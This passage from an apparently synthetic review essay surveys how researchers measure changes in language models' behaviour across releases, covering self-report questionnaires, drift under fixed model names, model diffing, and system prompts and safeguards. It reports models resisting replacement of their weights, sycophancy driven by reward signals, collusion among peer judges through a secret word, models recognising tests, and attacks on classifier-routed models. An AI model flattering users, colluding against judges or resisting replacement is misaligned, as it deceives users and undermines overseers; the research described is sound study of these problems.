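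*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched its tests of behavior more closely to the questionnaire statements. Its framework, STAR, turns each statement into a claim about the advice a model gives, then into realistic requests for advice. In one, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings. Each request has one answer that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After three reviewers checked every scenario, 2,262 remained, covering empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario, and another model matched each free-text reply to one of the two answers.

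Ten people also chose an answer for each scenario. To compare the models' claims with their conduct, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of these people agreed, because an obviously right answer could override a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison is somewhat loose, because a low rating on a seven-point scale need not mean a rate below 50%, and the models were told to commit to one action. A firmer result is that the models' ranking by self-rating often failed to predict their ranking by advice.

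Models sometimes describe themselves less favourably than they act. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between self-report and conduct. The gap was largest for acting rashly under strong emotion, where models often claimed more impulsiveness than they showed. Their conduct was quite stable, with a correlation of 0.933 between two halves of the test scenarios, so they had something stable to report despite the gap.

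A model answering questions about itself may instead be describing AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own results in nine behavioural tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.04. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.16. Showing the models the exact test questions raised these figures to 0.24 and 0.28, so asking about the model itself still gave no advantage. It also added a bias, since models predicted harmful behaviour less often for themselves than for a generic agent. A new release could therefore describe itself differently because it learned more about AI assistants in training, even if it behaves the same as before.

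### When self-ratings follow a real change

There is evidence that models differ in ways that persist across prompts, but it comes from judging their replies rather than from questionnaires. In *EigenBench* (2025), Chang, Piff and colleagues had models judge each other's answers against a written list of values. The answering models were not shown the criteria, and the judges were not told which model wrote each answer. The method gives more weight to judges whose own answers score well. In one experiment, the researchers combined five models with five persona prompts, such as "empathetic" and "corporate", and scored all 25 combinations for kindness. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%.

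The 21% is the share of total variance that comes from differences between the five models' average scores, with each average taken across personas. The rest counts as persona, including variance that arises because a prompt affects one model more than another. The split depends on the prompts chosen, and five similar personas would have left a larger share to the models. The result supports a lasting difference between models, but someone testing a single release under a single prompt could easily mistake the prompt's contribution for the model's.

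EigenBench scores also cannot show whether a change was made in the prompt or in the weights. Chang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with the "loving" character from Maiya and colleagues' work on character training. The model scored 1426 without the character, 1579 with it in the prompt, and 1573 with it trained into the weights. The researchers also asked eight models to rate their own kindness, and the ratings did not match the peer judgements. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight but ranked third among its peers, while Grok 4 gave itself full marks and ranked sixth.

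The best evidence for self-ratings comes from models that researchers deliberately made behave worse and then repaired. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment. They then realigned the models with training on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts were, and asked the models to rate themselves without showing them examples of their behaviour.

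| Training data | Measure (0 = harmless, 1 = harmful) | After harmful training | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of replies | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the trivia models' self-ratings recovered much further than their conduct. The full-size model's conduct returned almost to normal, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models' conduct recovered less. Someone who relied on their self-ratings would have overestimated the repair.

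### Why some self-ratings work and others do not

Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after a drastic change. Contreras and STAR ranked models from different companies. The differences between those models are subtler, and their scales may not match. But even a drastic change within one model does not always show up in its self-description.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned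 one. Yet when the researchers sampled ten replies to each question, these three gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

The form of the question explains part of this, because a choice between two extreme descriptions hid a change that appeared in graded self-ratings. On those ratings, the three versions that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36 in the other experiment, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

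The accuracy of self-ratings may also depend on the training data. Weckauff and colleagues interpret this using the persona selection model. After training on bad advice, a model may simply describe itself as a malicious character would, which requires no insight into its own workings. Other data may make the model's conduct harmful without much changing the part of the character that answers questions about itself. If so, self-ratings are accurate only when training happens to change both the model's conduct and its self-description.

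Models' self-reports can predict their conduct better when the questions are about a specific task. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between self-reports and conduct was 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, about as high as the correlation between people's stated intentions and their actions. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty, which the test measured through the models' confidence in their answers, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. For sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the earlier agreement came largely from the questionnaire influencing how the models behaved later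 in the conversation. Asking a new release about its sycophancy is therefore a poor way to find out whether it flatters users less than the previous one.

### How to mislead with a questionnaire, and what it is still good for

A developer could train a model on the published statements, and models already know a good deal about them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four common inventories and found that nearly all could tell which trait each statement measures. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for answers that would produce a given score, it missed by only 0.1 points per item on average, compared with about 2 for random answers. This shows that models can produce a score on request, but not whether they do so unasked. Using newly written statements makes it harder to train on the test. Peer judging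 is open to collusion. When Chang and colleagues told some models to include a secret word in their answers and favour answers containing it, those models' scores rose as more of them joined the test.

Training a model on a self-description can also change how it rates itself without changing how it behaves. Weckauff and colleagues trained some models first on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but the two groups' replies were about equally harmful.

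In other cases a new self-description does affect what a model chooses. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, after filtering out any mention of preferences or intentions. Models that had learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. The models were responding to written scenarios and could not act on their answers. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on the reactions of a person with a particular belief about themselves, such as being unlovable. The models' inventory answers shifted even when they answered as ordinary assistants, and most of the beliefs also changed performance on unrelated tasks.

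A changed score is therefore a reason to test conduct, provided the change is larger than the noise between two runs of the same model. It can suggest which conduct to test first, but conduct still needs testing when the score is unchanged. Testers can make the score more informative by balancing the statements, asking in several formats, and repeating the questions under different system prompts. They should also have people rate some replies. Contreras found that self-rated responsiveness correlated with model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18, so a tester who checked the questionnaire against model judges alone would have trusted it too much.

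Someone with access to a model's weights can also try to train it to report on itself more accurately. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers gave many copies of a model different known behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained a single add-on to make each copy describe its own behaviour, and tested it on copies left out of the training.

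## Repeating the same tests on deployed models over time

Outsiders without access to a model's weights can still send it the same prompts every few months and compare the answers. An early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 seemed to have deteriorated badly. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

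Much of this change was in the format of GPT-4's answers. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. GPT-4 had not become worse at programming, although a business that fed its code straight into other software would still have had a problem. For the prime-number questions, the researchers told the model to think step by step. The March version did so, in replies that averaged 638 characters, while the June version mostly gave a bare answer, averaging 4 characters. When the researchers asked both versions for a bare answer, the gap shrank to 60% for March and 51% for June.

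The opinion survey gave a clearer result. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions in March but only 22% in June, when it tended to reply that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so noise cannot explain the change. Kaplan calls these repeat runs the closest published counterpart to a null test.

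Testing on more than two dates helps show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly and found that its scores moved in steps, from March to April and again from June to July, which is consistent with OpenAI updating the model in those periods.

### The same model name a year apart

Chen and colleagues compared two versions with different dates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model requested under one fixed name stays the same. The prompt described a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages, and the model decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested a man or a woman from one of six backgrounds. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country, such as Utah or Sussex. Each run tested all 216 combinations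 of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

Facchini ran the experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later. The date in the name marks a fixed version, and the prompts were identical byte for byte.

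The table shows five of the nine effects Facchini measured in this model. Each is a Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The last two columns give the p-value for the change over the year, corrected for the number of tests.

| Effect on the investment | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p, counting calls | p, counting names |
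|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | under 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |

The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so differences at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 such comparisons if nothing had changed.

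It is much less certain which effects changed. Only six of the names were French, so the 5,400 calls are not 5,400 independent pieces of evidence about French founders. The model might have changed its response to one or two of those names for reasons unrelated to their being French. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter analysis that counts each name, rather than each call, as one observation. The correction then accounts for the nine tests, any of which could look significant by luck. For any effect to pass, the smallest of the nine p-values had to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The p-value for French names was 0.015, and no individual effect passed.

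The October run served as a null test. Over those five weeks the elite premium barely changed, and no difference between the two runs was significant after correction. The elite, French and British-university effects changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The female-founder effect changed about as much over the five weeks as over the year, so its change over the year may be pure noise.

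However, a single repeat run gives only a rough estimate of normal variation. Over the same five weeks, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88. This change did remain significant under the stricter correction, though neither Facchini's settings nor the model name returned with each response had changed. Facchini also chose the hypotheses about change only after collecting the first two rounds. The joint test is good evidence that something about GPT-4.1 changed, but a second study with several repeat runs at each date would make that evidence much stronger.

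### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change while keeping the same name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for example with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. Version drift is a change in the deployment layer, the first of the four explanations. Product drift introduces new weights and leaves the other three explanations possible.

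Outputs alone cannot show whether a model's dispositions changed or only how it is presented. If the premium for French names disappears, the cause could be retraining or a new default setting, and the answers might look the same either way. Facchini therefore claims only that the outputs returned under the model name had changed, and treats version drift as one interpretation.

Providers' documents show that both kinds of drift happen. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in a changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. A tester who looked only at the model's responses would have missed this notice.

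Some statistical tests check only whether two endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) return answers from the same distribution. Suppose a tester asks an endpoint 100 times in March and 100 times in June to pick a word, and it picks "serendipity" 60 times in March and 40 times in June. The tester pools the 200 answers, shuffles them into two random groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times. Fewer than one shuffle in a hundred produces a gap of 20 or more between the two groups' counts of "serendipity", so the endpoint has probably changed.

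Such a test can use any prompt, including ones with no bearing on honesty or flattery, so it is an easy way to find out when a fuller investigation is worthwhile. But a trivial change in the serving software could trigger it as easily as a new model, and a negative result applies only to the prompts the tester used. A tester can run a private copy for comparison if the weights are public, but has only previously saved answers to compare against if the model is closed.

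### When the old model disappears

Facchini also compared the four original models with their successors. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run, but the size and form of the preference changed. In all four pairs, the successor's effects differed from the original's in a joint test. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day, so the other three comparisons can't separate the effect of a new model from a year of possible drift.

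The successors also show how the choice of measure can mislead. DeepSeek's preference for the elite group shifted from how much money founders received to whether they were funded at all. Among founders who received money, the elite group's average advantage fell from €30,435 with the older model to €9,403 with its successor, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

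With Mistral, the elite premium seemed to more than double, from d = 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap in euros fell slightly, from about €24,000 to €20,000. Since d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, it rose because the new model's investments varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000.

Testers can make such comparisons only while both models are available or if they have saved the old one's answers. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a standard model range from none at Google to six months at OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic promises 60 days. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, yet New York City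 accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

### The same name, and a different conversation

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through gpt-5-chat-latest. Unlike the dated GPT-4.1 name, this name is not tied to a fixed version. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas over 20 turns. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test under the same name two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

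The researchers also ran the conversations in the ChatGPT app. The older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and referred the user to outside help far less often. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse in the app. Both API models were meant to match the app, so if the weights were the same, the deployment layer caused the differences.

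In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. The improvement appeared even larger in the API results. These figures come from only 14 conversations per condition, and the two graders' scores correlated at about 0.5, though the main results held with either grader alone.

### Manner by family, conduct by generation

Chen and colleagues had to pick their tasks in advance. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead used 500 ordinary user prompts to compare each model's replies with GPT-4o's on 40 traits, mostly of manner. A language model judged which of two replies was, for instance, friendlier or more verbose. Each trait's score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how often the judge could tell the replies apart on that trait and how consistently it then chose the same model. If the judge could tell the replies apart on friendliness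 in 80% of pairs and chose the tested model over GPT-4o as friendlier in 75% of those, the score would be 0.8 × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or 0.4.

For each family of models, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two releases on each trait and averaged these differences across traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, although the ChatGPT releases were closer together in time. A change of tone between two ChatGPT releases is therefore less unusual than the same change between two Claude releases.

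One result resembles the flattery example. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users on their questions much more than GPT-4o did, with a score of 0.55, while Gemini 3 Pro scored −0.03. The score for agreeing with the user changed only from 0.08 to 0.02. That small change is weak evidence that conduct stayed the same while manner changed, because few ordinary prompts give a model an occasion to agree or disagree, and a trait that rarely comes up scores near zero whatever the model would do. Testing conduct requires prompts that put the model under pressure.

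*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) provides tests that can be repeated on deployed models. Each test gives dozens of models the same set of public prompts, and most tests cost a few cents per model. In one test, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, begs for a backdated doctor's note, or wants praise for quitting a job to trade shares. The oldest third of the 38 models tested gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

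Parikh also coded how each model held its ground or gave in. Several of these habits varied by company rather than release date. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings and offered an alternative, while Google's cited their own rules and apologised when they gave in. In these scenes, conduct changed between generations, but parts of the manner stayed the same across each developer's models. Among these studies, this is the best evidence for the third explanation, that conduct itself changed, although all the scenes were short chats with reasoning switched off where possible. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the change.

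Another of Parikh's tests shows how much can depend on one word. In it, 45 models chose between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. The user either asked neutrally or sought agreement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Early GPT models endorsed an option 4 percentage points more often when the user added "right?", while the latest ones endorsed it 28 points less often. For Claude models, the difference went from +7 points to −32. This result alone would suggest that sycophancy has reversed.

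When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 20 points on average. This may be partly because "maybe" makes the claim itself weaker. Still, a tester who used only "right?" would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who used only "maybe?". The cat's name has no right answer, so a model indifferent to the user's confidence would score about zero, and a model that scores −28 is not obviously more honest than one that scores +28.

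The software around a model matters in agent work too. Parikh gave coding agents an instruction based on a claim that the project's own documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instruction without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own tool, and in all six in another tool. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but a comparison of two releases should still use the same tool for both.

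### Searching for changes nobody thought to test

Fixed tests find only the changes that their designers anticipated. Behavioural model diffing looks for the others by comparing two models' answers without deciding in advance what to look for. (Other methods compare the models' internal features.)

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an automated version. It works as follows:

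1. Both models answer the same prompts, which the program has sorted into groups by subject.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as "the second model gives vaguer answers".
3. Another language model sees that description and new answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each one fits.
4. The proposed difference survives only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of proposals tested.

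To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden persona through its prompt. They tested 36 personas four times each, and every run recovered the persona from prompts on other subjects. This is reassuring about the method's sensitivity, but it also means that the method responds to a change of instructions as readily as to new weights, so it can describe a difference without showing which of the two caused it.

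The method also found side effects that a standard test had missed. Pope and colleagues used a fact-editing technique to change ten individual facts in a small Llama model. Yes-or-no questions about the model's character showed almost no change. In longer answers, however, the edited model drifted into discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places, and it was more willing to justify harm. Results depended heavily on the prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences held up on prompts about character, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts about people and other real-world subjects.

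Testing depends less on a fixed set of prompts when an agent writes its own. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that prompts two models for up to ten rounds, follows up on odd responses, and may conclude that there is no difference. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. It also found behaviors that few testers would have thought to check. In a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the older model often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne.

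The agent was better at finding what had changed than when, and it failed one test. Google DeepMind gave it a model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The agent reported shorter replies, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but it missed the assumption about the user. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model's training, which had changed many other things besides the intended one. But commercial releases also change many things at once, and an agent that reports the most obvious differences could overlook a subtle one that matters more.

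### When developers know the questions

A test has to stay the same for results from different years to be comparable, and Parikh publishes every prompt so that others can repeat the work. But Parikh warns that such prompts can enter a model's training data. A developer could also train on them deliberately, as with published questionnaires. The next release might then resist the false claim that 5 × 9 = 54 but still give in on other sums. A model may also recognise a familiar test and behave better for that reason (the fourth explanation), and repeating the same prompts cannot rule this out.

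Parikh recommends using fresh scenes alongside the fixed ones. If a new release improves on the old prompts but not on comparable new ones, its developer has probably trained it on the test, whether or not anyone meant to. This comparison requires the old release's answers to the new prompts, which nobody outside the company can collect after the model is retired. Testers could prepare by writing more prompts than they need, running them all while the old model is still available, and publishing only some. The unpublished prompts would not be completely secret, because they still pass through the provider's servers.

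Fresh prompts do not help if the provider submits a different model for testing than the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. By the time Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions, the experimental one was no longer available, so they had to rely on answers that the leaderboard's operators had kept and published. The experimental version scored 0.97 for being more verbose than the public one and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic, out of a maximum of 1.

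## System prompts, filters and routing around an unchanged model

When two releases behave differently, the cause may lie in the weights, the deployment layer or both. A tester can separate them by holding one fixed and swapping the other. Suppose testers submit flawed business plans and count how often the model approves them. With access to both sets of weights and both system prompts, they could fill in all four cells of this table (the numbers are invented).

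| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 60% | 35% |
| New weights | 50% | 30% |

Approval fell by 30 points from the old release to the new one. The new prompt lowers it by 25 points on the old weights but only by 20 on the new ones, because the new weights already flatter less. The new weights account for the remaining 5 or 10 points. No single split is correct, so the testers should report that the prompt caused 20 to 25 of the 30 points.

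Outsiders rarely get all four cells, because the provider may have retired the old weights or never published the prompts. The best-documented public cases each cover two or three.

### Replaying Grok's old prompts

The public version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on X. In May 2025 an xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without permission, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the change. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which created a dated archive that outsiders could reuse.

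In September 2025, The New York Times tested Grok with different versions of xAI's system prompt. As The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates between May and July. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say without neutral statistics. Under the prompt of early July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

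In that July prompt, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the wording and reports that users noticed the shift within about a day.

The overall result was more mixed than the example suggests. FlowingData quotes the Times as finding that, by 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but the Times's own wording is the better guide because an answer can move right and still lean left.

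The number of answers that moved each way is weak evidence of a general move to the right. If 22 answers moved right and 14 left, for instance, tossing a coin for each answer would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The pattern by subject is more convincing, because economic answers would be unlikely to move one way and social answers the other by chance. The Times saw the leftward moves as a sign of how little control Musk has through prompts, which seems right. An instruction to distrust the media contains no position on abortion, so the model has to supply one from its training.

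The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together with the replay, this result is good evidence that the deployment layer produced the slant.

The replay is weaker evidence about what people on X saw, because the public bot may not have been running the same model as the API. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period. If the bot switched models around then, its users saw the combined effects of new weights and new prompts, while the replay isolated the effect of the prompts. The public bot also read other people's posts and searched the web, and the replay may not reproduce either.

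The published prompts may also have been incomplete. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder links this to the line about political incorrectness, but on 12 July xAI blamed older instructions that a code change upstream of the bot had brought back, and said the underlying language model was not involved. If those instructions were missing from the published files, nobody could have reproduced the episode by replaying the published prompts.

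### When the change began in training

The main cause of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a change in the model's weights, which replaying prompts would have missed. According to OpenAI's later, more detailed account, the update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. But a new reward signal based on users' clicks weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

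In a simplified example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The totals are equal when w is 2/7, or about 29%. Training favours candour below that weight and flattery above it. A developer could therefore raise the weight several times without visible harm, then make training favour flattery with one more small increase.

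The trial with a small share of users could not make up for the lack of a sycophancy test. OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up clicks and by which answers people preferred, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for something close to that. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in such a trial.

OpenAI edited the system prompt before it restored the old weights, and by its own account the edit relieved much of the problem. A prompt can suppress a tendency that came from training, so the edit's success does not show that the original prompt caused the flattery, though anyone who saw the flattery decrease at that point could reasonably have concluded that it did.

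### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic says that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights. When it launched version 5 of both in June 2026, it offered Fable to everyone and Mythos to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It added classifiers to Fable, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was to receive a notice. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

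Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one model, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in its more permissive safeguards.

At launch, one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards was invisible to users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the system card on "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" when users ask for help developing frontier language models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the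 safeguard visible.

Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who drew 1,000 requests at random from ordinary use would have missed it about 74% of the time (0.9997 to the power of 1,000). Someone who tested the model on building AI training systems would have met it constantly, and could have mistaken it for ignorance or for the model's own decision to hold back.

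### The apparent decline of July 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an extra classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer any requests it blocked.

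Some users concluded that the model itself had become worse, though the evidence that they did is thin. A blogger, paddo (2026), recalled two months later in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that "the community swore it was dumber". The evidence that performance fell is better. The company Mercor reran its own benchmarks and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Tasks | June release | July release |
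|---|---|---|
| Coding: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Coding: debugging from records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Agent work in professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in debugging, which can resemble a search for security holes because both involve looking for faults in software. If the model's weights had become worse, the other scores would probably have dropped too. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, and the pattern fits that explanation well.

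The scores do not show which model answered each task, though, and rerouting would have to be very common to explain the drop. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the coding benchmark overall. If it did equally well on the debugging tasks, and the rerouted tasks were typical, replacing Fable with Opus on every debugging task would lower the score by about 24 points. A 19-point drop would then mean that Opus answered roughly four-fifths of those tasks. If the benchmark counted blocked requests as failures, blocking about 28% of the tasks would have caused the same drop.

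*The Batch*'s *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Opus automatically, while the API refused them unless the tester had turned on the fallback. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A tester who changed this setting between releases would see a large fall or rise in the score even if the model had stayed the same. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, logs each switch to Opus, so a tester who uses it can sort the answers by model before comparing them.

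For version 5.1, Anthropic published scores for both configurations. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, which is why paddo calls the gap real. But if the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Comparing the two configurations task by task could be more precise. Anthropic's records of when the safeguards intervened are stronger evidence of the safeguards' effect than the gap is.

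### Safeguards that change measured conduct

Rerouting can also make a model look less well behaved. In a system card passage quoted by paddo, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks "measures slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallbacks are a safeguard against misuse, but the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. An outsider who saw only the scores could have blamed training for the difference.

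In Anthropic's tests of resistance to attack, the results depended heavily on which model answered. In the harder of two tests with a simulated attacker, classifiers diverted 64% of requests to a weaker model. All the successful attacks came from diverted requests, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable's weights resist attack better, because the classifiers had already removed the most suspicious requests, and the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Running Mythos on the diverted requests would give a fairer comparison. In a separate test in which the model operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model and eight were not.

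Changes to the safeguards also complicate comparisons between versions. paddo reports Anthropic's figure that the biology safeguards in version 5.1 block 85% fewer harmless questions. A biologist who upgraded from Fable 5 would get better answers partly because the safeguards blocked fewer questions. To measure improvement in the weights, a tester would have to compare answers only on questions that neither version's safeguards diverted, or compare the two versions of Mythos.

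### What a published prompt leaves out

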